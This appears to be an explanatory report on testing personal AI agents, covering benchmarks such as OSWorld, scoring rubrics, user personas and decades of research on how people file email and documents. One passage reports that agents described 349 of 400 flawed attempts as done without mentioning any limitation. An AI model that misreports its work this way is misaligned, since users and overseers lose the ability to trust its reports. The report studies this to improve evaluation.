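# Testing personal AI agents on people's own tasks

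## Personal agents and the tasks they are usually tested on

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, using that person's accounts, files and history. It can find the right email thread, attach a file and send the reply, whereas a chatbot only drafts the email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Personal LLM Agents*, trace the idea back through Alexa (2014) and Siri (2011). They define the current generation as agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT) and work closely with personal data and devices.

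OpenClaw is an open-source agent that anyone can run and modify. Claude Cowork is a commercial agent from the AI company Anthropic. Both browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop programs for their users, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). Meta's Muse handles errands from a phone. Reviewer Elton Jones gave it ten tasks for the October 2026 Tom's Guide article *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*.

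A personal agent works with one person's email, files, notes and records, and people keep these very differently. Researchers in personal information management (PIM), the study of how individuals keep, organise and find again their own information, observed this long ago. But the usual tests and demonstrations are not based on any particular person. The agent books a flight, buys a product or puts a meeting on a calendar, and the right result would be much the same for any user.

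### How an agent benchmark runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *OSWorld 2.0* is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, and one of its 108 tasks is an expense claim.

To test an agent on an expense claim, for example, testers first put a computer into a known state. A reimbursement guide is open on the screen, an inbox holds receipts and e-tickets, a bank site lists the travel charges, and an earlier expense report contains the employee's details. The testers tell the agent to submit the claim. It looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and repeats this for up to 500 steps. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. When the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the files and websites. The testers then reset everything so the next agent starts from the same state.

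Testers score an agent's result against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A toy example in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) has two criteria. The agent must fill in a missing June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file, and a program checks that C5 shows 200 and that no other cell has changed. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* average 27.25 checkpoints each, and an agent may satisfy them in any order. Testers usually compute a success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent met every required criterion. Many also give a partial score, the average share of criteria met.

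Some results are hard to check with a simple program. Whether an email suits its recipient is a matter of judgement, so testers use an LLM judge, a language model that marks an agent's work against a rubric. XLANG Lab and collaborators use one for only 11.53% of the total score. Simple programs can also miss mistakes. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the waypoints, an agent can get credit for a driving route.

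The inbox and the bank account belong to a persona, the real, invented or composite person whose data and preferences a benchmark uses. The record of this person's past activity that the agent receives is the user history. *OSWorld 2.0* keeps names, dates, amounts and earlier submissions consistent with one profile per task. It also adds a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and answers the agent's questions using only facts written down for that task. This keeps the test fair across agents, but the simulated user cannot hold a preference that nobody wrote down.

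When a test uses several personas, evaluators must also choose between a pooled and a per-user average. A pooled average is taken over all items, so a person with more items counts for more. A per-user average scores each person first and then weights everyone equally.

### Why booking, shopping and scheduling

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* showed edited excerpts of "life tasks", including getting an appointment at the DMV (the American motor-vehicle office), hunting for an apartment, finding a pediatrician and buying low-carb snacks. A video from the same launch shows someone sitting in a chair and instructing the computer by voice. Fortune (2026) wrote that the exchange looked "seamless, albeit staged".

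The focus on such tasks predates language models. Most commercial assistants of the 2010s ran on templates, as Li and colleagues describe. For each function, a developer specified in advance what it did, which phrases should trigger it, which details it needed and which steps it followed. The method was reliable but laborious, and most apps supported either no automated tasks or only simple ones. Writing a template makes sense only if many people want the same thing done in the same way, which probably explains much of why assistants became known for alarms and music.

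Language models removed that constraint, but agents are still usually tested on errands, for good practical reasons. A booking has a clear end state, since the appointment either exists or it doesn't. It needs little private data beyond a name, a place and a date, and it is easy to reset, at least on a mock website. Live accounts can make setup less reliable. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page warns that the eight Google Drive tasks in the original OSWorld may fail during setup because of changes in network address. People watching a demonstration also understand a booking at once, whereas they can't tell whether an agent has put a stranger's receipts in the right folder.

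Privacy also limits which tasks test-makers can obtain. XLANG Lab and collaborators point out that real workflows rarely become public because they involve sensitive data, in-house tools and local conventions. They tried questionnaires in which people described a task and supplied the files, but kept few of those tasks because respondents misjudged the difficulty and seldom answered follow-up questions. Although their benchmark aims to be realistic, a small trained team produced about 90% of it, drawing on tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own work.

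Generic tasks are still useful. If two agents start from the same state and face the same checks, a difference in their scores is at least partly a difference between the agents. An agent that cannot reliably fill in a form also cannot reliably fill it in the way a particular person likes. Publishing the tasks also lets outsiders inspect them. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the original OSWorld and found that about 10% of its tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them, and that about 15% needed only a text terminal, although the benchmark is supposed to measure work on a graphical screen. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, with the help of over 67,000 human annotations, to see where in a run agents go wrong. Work on that scale needs material that strangers are allowed to read, which excludes a real person's mailbox.

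### How far the scores have risen

Several tests now share the name OSWorld, and their scores are not directly comparable. Xie and colleagues released the first in April 2024, with 369 mostly short tasks; the median task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* presented a revised version in July 2025, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces that version's official ranking. *OSWorld 2.0* followed in June 2026 with new tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

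That newest test has gone through several releases, some with a subset that runs without internet access. Many of the figures come from the companies that sell the models, for instance in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The software company Vellum has republished an earlier Anthropic table. Steel.dev warns on its leaderboard that Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading for that table.

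| Test | Success rate | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (2024) | best agent 12.24%; people 72.36% | – | Xie and colleagues |
| OSWorld-Verified, ranking of August 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 86.0%; best agent system: 90.2% | – | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 release | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| OSWorld 2.0, August 2026 release, modified by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 41.7% | 77.9% | Vellum |
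| OSWorld 2.0, August 2026 release, offline subset | – | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | – | Claude Fable 5.2: 89.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 79.5% | Anthropic |

The share of short desktop tasks that agents complete has risen from about one in eight to roughly nine in ten, too large a rise to be explained by cleaning up the task files. The human figure comes from the original tasks, so it is only a rough guide to how people would do on the revised set.

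Results on the long tasks are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra appears twice in the table, with scores seven points apart, because the two rows use different versions of the test and perhaps different ways of running it. A gap of that size between two models tested on different versions is therefore very little evidence that one is better. The newest results are also partial scores, which overstate an agent's usefulness to someone who needs the whole job finished. A finance department may send back an expense claim with 25 of its 27 details right, for example. Claude Fable 5.1 satisfied 77.9% of the checkpoints on average but completed only 41.7% of the tasks.

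Ordinary office work in a browser is now almost too easy to be a useful test of the best models. Artificial Analysis built 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and the top three models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The firm tried various ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that could separate the best models on browser use. It therefore published its findings instead of a ranking.

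Among 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the agents reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation. A user who cannot trust these reports has to check the work. Checking reduces the delegation value, which is what a person gains by handing over a task, minus the time and effort spent on instructing, checking and repairing.

### Rare, idiosyncratic, underspecified, tacit

The word "personal" covers at least four properties, and a task can have any one of them without the others, so it would be too vague to conclude that the remaining difficulty lies in personal tasks.

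A request's rarity depends only on how often people make it. Many requests are individually rare but together make up a large share of the total, known as the long tail. For example, few people will ever ask an agent to reclaim the sales tax on a hotel bill from a trip abroad, but the tax office prescribes the form and the deadline, and the correct result does not depend on the claimant's habits. Covering the long tail therefore requires many kinds of task, though not necessarily many kinds of person.

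Filing expenses is the reverse case. It is one of the most common office chores, but people do it in their own ways. One consultant submits a claim after every trip and renames each receipt so that the date comes first. Her colleague puts all his receipts in a single folder and claims once a quarter. If both give an agent the same instruction, the correct result is different for each of them. This makes filing expenses an idiosyncratic task, which is a task whose correct result depends on how a particular person does things.

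Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, write an ordinary agent's way of choosing an action as π(a | s, h), where the action a depends on the state s of the outside world and the agent's own internal state h, which includes what it has gathered so far. For a personalised agent this becomes π(a | s, h, pᵤ), where pᵤ stands for the preferences of user u, and the measure of success changes from a single R to an Rᵤ for each user. A generic benchmark has one R for everybody, so it can contain a thousand expense claims without testing whether an agent would file the consultant's differently from her colleague's. To test this, it needs at least two personas who give the same instruction and want different results.

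An underspecified request leaves out details that the agent needs to carry it out correctly. For example, "File my expenses from Lisbon" omits the card and the account code. Finding the missing details need not require knowledge of the user's habits. In the *OSWorld 2.0* expense claim, the account codes are in the guide and the employee's details are in an earlier report, and the agent should ask the user if the evidence conflicts. A competent temp who had never met the employee could do it. The task is a demanding test of finding information, and in June 2026 agents did it badly, often guessing when they should have asked. But a high score would not show that an agent can adapt to anyone's habits. An idiosyncratic task can also be fully specified, since the consultant could write out her whole method in the request.

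OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling in routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. That is a sensible policy for underspecified requests, but it depends heavily on which gaps count as routine. The colleague considers the name of a receipt file a minor detail, while the consultant relies on file names to find her files again.

Other preferences are tacit, meaning that a person acts on them but has not stated them and may find them hard to state. For example, the consultant might never claim for a coffee on a day when the client paid for dinner. If somebody asked for her rules, she would explain the dates and the file names but wouldn't think of the coffee, so a question from the agent would not help much. The pattern is visible only in what she did, so a test of it needs a user history with enough past claims to show it.

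The survey divides preferences by how the system learns them, into explicit ones that users specify and implicit ones that the system infers from behaviour. This is close to dividing them by whether the user could explain them, but not the same. An agent might infer from old claims that the consultant puts the date first, and that preference is implicit under the survey's division, although she could have explained it in one sentence. She might not recognise the rule about her coffee, however, even if the agent read it back to her.

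## How people manage their own information, and how much they differ

The consultant and her colleague are invented, but researchers have been describing people like them for more than forty years. These researchers have toured people's offices and computers, counted files and folders, and watched people look for things they had kept. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), a review, describes how the field grew with the personal computer, which let ordinary users build their own digital collections. The studies below did not test AI agents, so any conclusions about agent tests are inferences, some of them from studies of software that few people still use.

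### Filers, pilers and the people in between

In 1983 Thomas Malone described two ways of organising an office. Filers keep a neat, structured system, while pilers let paper accumulate in heaps. Gwizdka and Chignell (2007), in *Individual Differences*, review later classifications and find them much alike, even though they cover different tools. For example, Bellotti and colleagues (2005) report that Wendy Mackay divided email users in 1988 into prioritisers and archivers by how they handled the large volume of incoming messages. Roughly, prioritisers stayed in control of their email and archivers did not.

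Whittaker and Sidner (1996), in *Email Overload*, interviewed 20 office workers at the software company Lotus, from administrative assistants to senior managers, and obtained mailbox counts for 18 of them. The average inbox held 2,482 items, while the average person had filed 858. If people had dealt with each message once, by answering it where necessary and then deleting or filing it, their inboxes would have held only a few unread messages.

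Whittaker and Sidner sorted people into three types by how they manage their inboxes. Frequent filers clear the inbox constantly, spring cleaners clear it occasionally, and no-filers leave everything in it and search for what they need. *From User Needs to Opportunities in Personal Information Management* uses similar labels for people who keep short notes, calling them minimalists, packrats or periodic sweepers.

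The averages describe the Lotus group poorly. On average, people kept 53% of their mail in the inbox, but inboxes held about 74% of all the mail in the study, based on the averages of 2,482 inbox messages and 858 filed ones per person. People with the most mail must therefore have kept an especially large share of it in the inbox. A test persona with exactly those average counts might not match anyone's mailbox at Lotus.

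People also fit the categories less neatly than the names suggest. *Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later* (Fisher, Brush and colleagues, 2006) examined 600 mailboxes at a high-tech company. Inboxes were about as large as in 1996, and archives had grown tenfold. There was little sign of distinct strategies, and most people fell into a middle ground.

Boardman and Sasse (2004), in *Stuff Goes into the Computer and Doesn't Come Out*, found much the same in interviews. Only ten of their 31 participants fit the existing email categories, eight as frequent filers and two as no-filers. The other 21 mixed several strategies. They filed some new messages at once, usually ones of lasting value such as shopping receipts. They deleted spam, left the rest in the inbox and occasionally had a clear-out. One participant spent ten minutes a day filing important messages, rarely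 got round to the others, and then cleared about 1,500 from the inbox during a train journey.

Boardman and Sasse concluded that earlier classifications exaggerate the extremes, which suggests that one tidy persona and one messy one don't give a benchmark enough variety. An agent could handle both well and still mishandle a more common kind of mailbox, whose owner files receipts the same day but has left a thousand other messages unfiled.

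### Messages left as reminders

Inboxes at Lotus were full largely because people left messages there that they hadn't finished dealing with. A message might ask for something that would take days, or contain a long document that the recipient had only half read. It might not seem important until later messages arrived, or it might belong to a conversation in which someone had yet to reply. Filing these messages would have put them out of sight, and one participant told Whittaker and Sidner, "I do have to count on tripping over them".

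Five people had tried keeping a separate email folder for things to do. Four gave it up because they had to remember to open the folder, whereas they saw the inbox whenever they read new mail. The fifth kept hers in use by rearranging the screen so that the folder appeared directly above the first unread message.

Suppose the consultant now tells her agent to tidy her inbox, which contains 400 messages, all opened. Twelve of them are her to-do list. They include a contract to sign by Friday, a client's question that she can't answer until she has checked a figure, and a report she is halfway through. She hasn't flagged them or written the tasks down anywhere else, because seeing the messages every morning has always been enough to remind her. The agent archives all 400, deletes nothing and reports that the inbox is clear.

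A program then counts the archived messages and confirms that a search still finds all of them, so the agent passes. On Friday the consultant forgets the contract. She had left it in the inbox as a reminder, and although she could have found it in seconds, she didn't think to look.

A rubric that gave equal credit for each message would hide most of the damage, because the agent would score 97% for correctly archiving the other 388. An LLM judge might also miss the problem. If the agent moved the twelve messages into a new "To do" folder, the judge would probably approve, although four of the five people at Lotus who tried this arrangement abandoned it.

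To catch the mistake, testers have to know which messages the persona uses as reminders and check that they stay where she will see them. They also need a second persona with the same 400 messages who keeps his tasks in a separate app and wants his inbox empty. Otherwise an agent could pass by never archiving anything. This design goes well beyond Whittaker and Sidner's evidence, which shows only that people at Lotus used their inboxes for reminders.

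People keep reminders in other places too. Boardman and Sasse's participants left bookmarks unfiled as reminders, and one created a folder called "submit here" for a job he had previously tracked on paper. Gwizdka and Chignell note that people also email reminders to themselves. An agent could therefore do similar harm by filing a loose document from the desktop, or by deleting a message because the sender and recipient are the same person.

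### One person, several systems

Boardman and Sasse asked 31 people for a tour of their files, email and web bookmarks. People organised their files most thoroughly. Among the eight participants followed for longer, about 3% of files were unfiled, compared with 42% of email and 39% of bookmarks. Only eight of the 31 put serious effort into organising all three collections, and two put little into any of them. The other 21 organised their files, or their files and email, and neglected the rest. Across the three tools, the participants had 16 different combinations of strategies.

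People also divided the same material differently in each tool. The most common file folders were for projects (34%). Email folders were split fairly evenly between long-term roles such as teaching (22%), projects (20%) and individual contacts (18%), while 61% of bookmark folders were for topics. One participant kept all the email from a major project in a single folder but had a hierarchy of folders for its files, including different versions of a report. An agent that applied her file hierarchy to her email would make the two consistent, but she probably wouldn't want that.

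Boardman and Sasse suggest some practical reasons for the difference. People write many of their own files and expect to use them again, so filing seems worth the trouble. Email arrives whether they want it or not, and they can sort it by sender or date without creating folders.

People also look for things differently depending on the tool. Jones, Wenning and Bruce (2014), in *How Do People Re-find Files, Emails and Web Pages?*, watched 17 people find their own items again. Participants first listed recent items and described why they might need each one later, without naming it. Two to four weeks later, the researchers read out some of these reasons and asked them to find the items as quickly as possible. For files, people began by clicking through folders 84% of the time and by searching 6% of the time. For email, they began by searching 42% of the time and with folders 20%.

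How people keep information is related to how they look for it. People who did little to organise their email searched first in 58% of attempts to find something, compared with 14% for those who organised more. These percentages are rough because there were only 17 participants.

In 2004, Jaime Teevan and colleagues compared how filers and pilers search. According to a chapter by Gwizdka and Chignell, the two groups used keyword search about equally often but in different places. Filers searched their own files and the whole web, while pilers searched within particular websites, usually after browsing. However, a table in the same chapter lists filers as relying more on keyword search, so it is unclear whether the two groups used it equally often.

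A tester could infer from this that a filing task should also be judged by whether the owner can find the document again in her usual way. Checking only that the document is in a sensible folder misses this. A better test would record where the persona normally looks first and check whether the document is there. For example, if she sorts email by sender, an agent that forwards her a message and archives the original makes it harder to find, however good the new subject line is, because the forwarded copy is listed under a different sender.

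People can also have good reason to keep bad habits. Boardman and Sasse followed their eight participants for an average of 286 days, and six reported no change of strategy. One called the existing system "broken" but preferred it to running two systems during a changeover. An agent that replaced it with a better one would make that person run both during the switch.

The two people who changed their strategies credited much of the change to the study, because the interviews had made them think about their folders. Twelve of the original 31 participants had started tidying while the researchers were present. Anyone who builds a persona from a real person's data should therefore probably copy the data before asking about it.

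### Do the differences lie in people or in their tools?

Gwizdka and Chignell recommend that researchers explain this variety by first asking how the environment, the task and the tools shape what someone does, then looking for differences between groups such as occupations, and only then turning to individual ability and personality. To illustrate the influence of the environment, they borrow Herbert Simon's image of an ant that walks a complicated path over sand dunes because the dunes are complicated.

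In one of their examples, a company's IT department deletes every message after 45 days. An employee's inbox is then short because of the policy and may not reflect how she prefers to manage her email. Tasks also affect how people organize information. A traveller can reuse the same folders for two conference trips because both involve flights, a hotel and a registration, but a new kind of project requires new decisions about categories.

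Gwizdka and Chignell expect people to differ even after accounting for all this. Waiters in the same restaurant do the same job, but some memorise orders while others write them down, and some take the whole order at once while others take it course by course. In their own earlier experiment, people who scored higher on a working-memory test found messages in an inbox faster. In another experiment, people with low spatial ability found only about half as many targets in an unusual visual display of a hierarchy. Both results are about how well people find things, not how they choose to arrange them.

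In *Mac Users Do It Differently*, Dinneen and Frissen (2020) had 348 people run a program that scanned the folders they managed, about 50 million files in all, and answer questionnaires about their personality and sense of direction. The researchers compared the answers with the size and structure of each collection. Every correlation lay between −0.18 and 0.16, and most were close to zero. Even where personality and sense of direction together predicted something, such as the total number of files, they explained less than 7.4% of the variation.

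The operating system made a much bigger difference. Dinneen and Frissen's averages include these:

| Average per collection | Mac | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 106,000 | 45,000 | 61,000 |
| Folders | 19,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Files per folder | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfiled files | 3 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Empty folders | 8% | 13% | 5% |

Dinneen and Frissen could not explain the gap with the demographic data or any feature of the systems they knew of. The study did not assign computers at random, so people who choose Macs may differ from other people in ways that the questionnaires missed.

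In *How do we find personal files?*, Bergman, Whittaker and colleagues (2012) asked 289 people to retrieve 1,109 of their own files. Mac and PC users took different amounts of time, which the researchers traced to how people had organised their folders rather than to the interface design. The study does not explain why Mac and PC users organise their folders differently.

*What's in People's Digital File Collections?* (Dinneen and Julien, 2019) shows that the same 348 collections also differed by occupation and use. Collections used only for personal matters typically contained 45,000 to 85,000 files, while those of IT staff ranged from 61,000 to 829,000. Knowledge workers, such as doctors, journalists and librarians, had about half as many folders as students. They also had proportionally more text documents than people with purely personal collections, but presentations made up close to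 0% of their files.

Dinneen and Frissen found that people's file collections varied enormously, and that a few broad personality traits did little to predict their size and shape. They call PIM personal but also highly circumstantial, and suggest looking at tools, outside constraints and combinations of factors. Their program recorded no file names, so it could have counted the consultant's folders but not detected that she starts file names with the date.

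For testers, the dispute matters most when writing personas. A language model will readily invent a conscientious, introverted accountant and give her perfectly tidy folders to match. On Dinneen and Frissen's evidence, that pairing would come from a stereotype. It is safer to copy the habits of real people and record their operating system, their job and any company rules that apply to them.

The cause of a habit also affects where an agent should apply it. Suppose the employee with the 45-day deletion policy asks the same agent to manage her private email. Her work inbox has always been short, and an agent that mistook this for a preference might delete years of family messages. Testers could check for this error by giving the agent both the work history and the policy, then asking it to tidy the private account.

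### Homes, notes and the age of the evidence

The early studies were mostly about office workers, researchers and students. A more recent online survey covered how 333 adults, most of them women and most living in Australia, managed household records such as bills, payslips and warranties. Of these adults, 69% used email to manage the records, and about half of those relied on the inbox alone. Among respondents who also had email for work or study, 65% sorted it into folders, while only 39% sorted their home email.

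Respondents often did not keep their records the way they wanted to. Only 8% said the inbox was where they would most like to keep them. Among those who did leave records there, 55% would have liked an automatic system to sort them into folders, and 32% preferred to leave them alone. Some worried that they would overlook a task if a message no longer came through the inbox. Respondents found the survey through social media, so the percentages may not hold for other groups. Still, the answers suggest that an agent that copies someone's past behaviour may preserve an arrangement that person doesn't want.

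Ferreira, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *How People Manage Knowledge in their "Second Brains"*, interviewed seven computer science researchers at a Brazilian laboratory who used Obsidian, an app for writing and linking notes. How they planned to find a note again strongly influenced how they stored it. One put new notes in an inbox folder, sorted them about once a week and added tags for "future me". Another relied mainly on folders. A third said that moving a note to another folder felt like ticking an item off a paper list. If an agent moved that person's notes to tidy them, it would in effect mark unfinished work as done. Seven specialists are too few to show how common these habits are, but they resemble habits that researchers found among email users decades earlier.

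Some of the older findings are out of date. The Lotus email program did not group messages into conversations, so every reply took up its own line, and replies made up 12% of the average inbox. In 2004, most of Boardman and Sasse's participants described search as a last resort. By 2009, when Jones and colleagues collected their data, search was the most common first choice for finding email, and people whose operating systems had better search used it more. Although Boardman and Sasse relied on what people said and Jones and colleagues watched what people did, better technology probably accounts for part of the change. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Steve Whittaker and colleagues on how people find email again, as a sign that people were moving away from folders and leaving more mail in the inbox.

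Other findings have lasted better. In 2009, people still preferred to reach their files by clicking through folders, despite years of improvement in desktop search. *Searching Personal Collections* also reports that filing an email well is difficult because a person has to guess what she will need it for later, which has more to do with people than with software. The need for a visible reminder seems similar, and applies as much to a heap of paper as to an inbox. A tester can reasonably borrow these patterns from the older studies, but should take folder counts, inbox sizes and search rates from current data. Even the 348 file collections date from 2016 to 2018 and cover only people who kept files on their own machines.

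Agents will probably change people's habits again. *Searching Personal Collections* describes a feedback loop in which systems adapt to their users and users then adapt to the systems. One of Jones and colleagues' participants wanted an email whose subject was foreign exchange. The participant searched for "currency" and "money", looked in a folder called Money, and then found the message by sorting the inbox by sender. A language model would very likely have linked those search words to foreign exchange at once. People who can rely on such searches may stop filing, and if they do, personas based on today's mailboxes will need replacing too.

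### What a test would have to vary

Gwizdka and Chignell attribute the diversity of personal information management to a combination of people, tasks, tools and context. They were writing about research on human behaviour, so applying their list to agents is an extrapolation. But each item corresponds to a way an agent could score well without adapting to anyone.

Most of Boardman and Sasse's participants were organised in one tool and careless in another. If a test varies only the person, an agent might pass by labelling the consultant tidy and her colleague untidy, then sorting her files into folders and leaving his unsorted. Boardman and Sasse's results suggest that this would soon fail in practice. The test should therefore include the consultant's email as well as her files, with a history in which she treats them differently.

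Tests also need to vary the task, because an agent may have learned where the consultant puts new receipts without knowing how she looks for old ones or which messages she has left in view as reminders. Testers could ask it to file, find and clear away items in the same account.

Context includes whether a person is at work or at home, who else depends on the material, and what rules apply. For example, her employer may require a particular naming scheme for client documents, while she can name her household bills however she likes. The correct way to file an invoice then differs between work and home, even on the same laptop.

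Testing every combination would quickly become a lot of work. Ten people, five tasks, three tools and two contexts make 300 combinations, each of which needs a believable history and somebody who knows the right answer. Testers can reduce the work by starting from one well-documented case and changing one thing at a time. If the consultant's colleague gives the same instruction on the same kind of computer, under the same company rules, a difference in the correct result can't come from the software or the employer. Testers would still need many such pairs to judge how well an agent works for people in general.

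Some changes should not affect what the agent does. For example, testers could add a line to the consultant's profile describing her as disorganised, but leave her files and past actions as they are. The agent should still start the next receipt's file name with the date, because her existing receipts are named that way.

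## Choosing which tasks to test

Testers choose the tasks before they vary the people, tools and contexts. They can write tasks themselves, collect requests that users have posted, or sample the logs of an agent already in use. They can also start from surveys of how people spend their time and what help they would pay for. The choice matters because an agent that does well on the most common requests may do badly on the tasks people most need help with.

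### Lists written by designers

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 400 tasks, 100 each in shopping, food, gaming and DIY. Mercor picked the four areas and recruited 47 experts, such as chefs, tradespeople and personal shoppers, to write the requests and rubrics. The equal split makes the areas easy to compare, but it isn't evidence that people want as much help with gaming as with food.

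In one published example, the user is a persona, a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, who wants two suggestions for a laptop that costs at most $800 and can run a game he plays with his brother. An expert decided what would satisfy him, and the rubric has nine criteria, including minimum scores for the processor and the graphics card. A shopping expert can set requirements for a graphics card but wouldn't know personal details such as how he files his receipts.

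Mercor's experts at first wrote short requests that did not say exactly what they wanted. The models often left out things the experts expected, such as a price or a link, so Mercor added a passage to each request stating what the expert expected. This made the marking fairer, but it also made the requests much less vague, and people who use an agent at home don't add such a passage.

Companies that sell agents also list uses for them in advertisements. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reviewed the advertised uses of 102 agent products, and many participants in the accompanying study were unsure what agents could do. Unsure users are likely to try the uses they have seen advertised, so the designers' ideas may also affect what users request.

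### What people already ask agents to do

Some test-makers have made tasks by filtering the requests in OpenClaw users' public posts. These requests have real wording and real motives, but people choose what to post. They are probably more likely to post about an agent that rebuilt a photo archive overnight than about one that found an old warranty.

An agent's logs also include the dull requests. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) covers hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Productivity and learning accounted for 57% of requests to the agent, according to the summary *AI Agent Adoption Study*. The market research firm EMARKETER puts media and entertainment at 16% and shopping at 10%, which brings the total for these four broad topics to about 83%. Over time, users moved from media and travel to more demanding subjects,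 so travel may be more typical of early requests than later ones.

Other logs show a quite different mix of tasks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that programming accounts for 58% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. It also notes that usage studies rely heavily on platforms based in the United States. A developer marketplace and a consumer browser attract different people, and neither log represents everyone who might want a personal agent.

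The mix of tasks also depends on whether testers count users or tokens. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens across those accounts. Testers who sample tasks in proportion to tokens will therefore give this small group much more weight than its share of users. The choice is the same as the one between a pooled and a per-user average, but testers make it before running the agent.

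Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers so that no researcher had to read the messages. That protects users, but it gives only the share of each category, which isn't enough detail for a tester to build a task. The labels are also coarse. Each Codex user counts as a developer, a general knowledge worker or a personal user, depending on which label fits most of that user's recent requests, so a programmer who asks for help with a tax return once a year counts only as a developer.

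Logs omit requests that people have not yet thought to make. Among organisations with business accounts, 17.3% of active users had used Codex, many times the share for personal accounts. Johnston and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to differences in skills, managers' expectations, and access to files and systems. Requests also change quickly. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. A benchmark based on January's log would have missed much of what people were requesting by June.

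### Estimating the unseen tail

Testers can still use a log to estimate roughly how much it has missed. Suppose they sort 1,000 logged requests into kinds and find that 300 are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, then gives about a 30% chance that the next request will be of a new kind.

We can see why by comparing each of the 1,000 requests with the other 999. For 300 of them, none of the others is of the same kind, so each of those 300 would have looked new to someone who had only the rest of the log. The next request will be compared with all 1,000, which is almost the same test, so it has about a 30% chance of being a new kind.

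Let pₖ be the probability that a request is of kind k. After N independent requests, the chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ, because a kind must be absent from all N requests and then appear in the next one. The number of kinds seen exactly once, n₁, has expected value Σ N pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing this by N gives the first formula for a log one request shorter. So n₁/N estimates the unseen share, and the testers don't need to know the probabilities or how many kinds exist. With 1,000 independent requests, the estimate will usually be within a few percentage points.

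The rule also shows why keeping only the common requests is risky. Suppose another 100 kinds appear exactly twice, making up 200 requests. If one of these requests is set aside, its kind appears once in the rest of the log, so about 20% of future requests should belong to kinds that the log contains once. Adding the 30% that will be of new kinds leaves only about 50% for kinds the log contains at least twice. A benchmark limited to those repeated kinds would match 70% of the old log but only about half of future requests.

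All of this depends on how finely the testers draw the kinds. The following invented figures could all describe the same 1,000 requests:

| What counts as one kind | Example | Requests alone in their kind | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad topic | Money | 0 | about 0% |
| A task | Filing an expense claim | 300 | 30% |
| A task done in a particular way | Filing a quarterly claim from one folder of receipts | 800 | 80% |

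The four broad topics in the Comet data are like the first row. They show that requests are concentrated by subject, but "productivity" could still include a very long tail of different tasks.

For testing, it makes sense to group two requests together if an agent that can do one can very probably do the other. The consultant's expense claim and her colleague's may then be different kinds of task, even though both people typed the same sentence. Testers who sort requests by their wording would miss this and underestimate how many different results an agent has to produce.

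The rule also assumes that the next request comes from the same users and the same product as the earlier ones. If one person repeats a weekly chore, that chore looks well covered even if nobody else wants it, so a new user's first request is more likely to be new than the rule estimates. Testers can check the estimate by listing the kinds of request from the earlier months and counting how many requests in the final month fall outside that list. But they can't use the rule to estimate what people would ask for if they knew an agent could do it.

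### LifeVal and the price of perfect help

OpenAI tried to find those missing requests by asking people what help they would value. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of personal tasks such as finding childcare, moving home and managing money. The researchers began with the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study, which has comparable data from 25 countries. Both are collections of diaries in which people record a full day's activities.

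Hours alone would have been a poor way to choose tasks. Some tasks that take little time, such as filing a tax return, can matter a great deal, and an assistant can't take over sleep, which fills much of people's time. Yang and colleagues therefore surveyed willingness to pay among 3,837 people, recruited to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income. They kept only the 1,826 respondents who correctly answered all five questions checking their attention and their understanding of what the assistant could do.

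The survey told respondents to imagine a "perfect digital superassistant" that gives perfect advice, carries out digital tasks, knows their preferences perfectly and makes no mistakes. It could not do physical work, and respondents would have to pay for anything it bought. For each of up to 30 activities, respondents stated the most they would have paid for the assistant's help over all of 2025, and they could answer zero.

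To limit the effect of extreme answers, the researchers lowered every valuation above the 95th percentile for an activity to that percentile and then took the average. They divided a target of 800 tasks among the activities in proportion to these averages, rounding each down to a whole number:

tasks for an activity = ⌊800 × its value ÷ total value of all eligible activities⌋

After rounding, 148 categories had at least one task, for a total of 702 tasks. Yang and colleagues estimate that Americans would pay over $1.7 trillion a year for help with these categories. The largest groups by value are household activities and services ($505 billion), caring for and helping others ($329 billion), personal care ($239 billion) and education ($190 billion).

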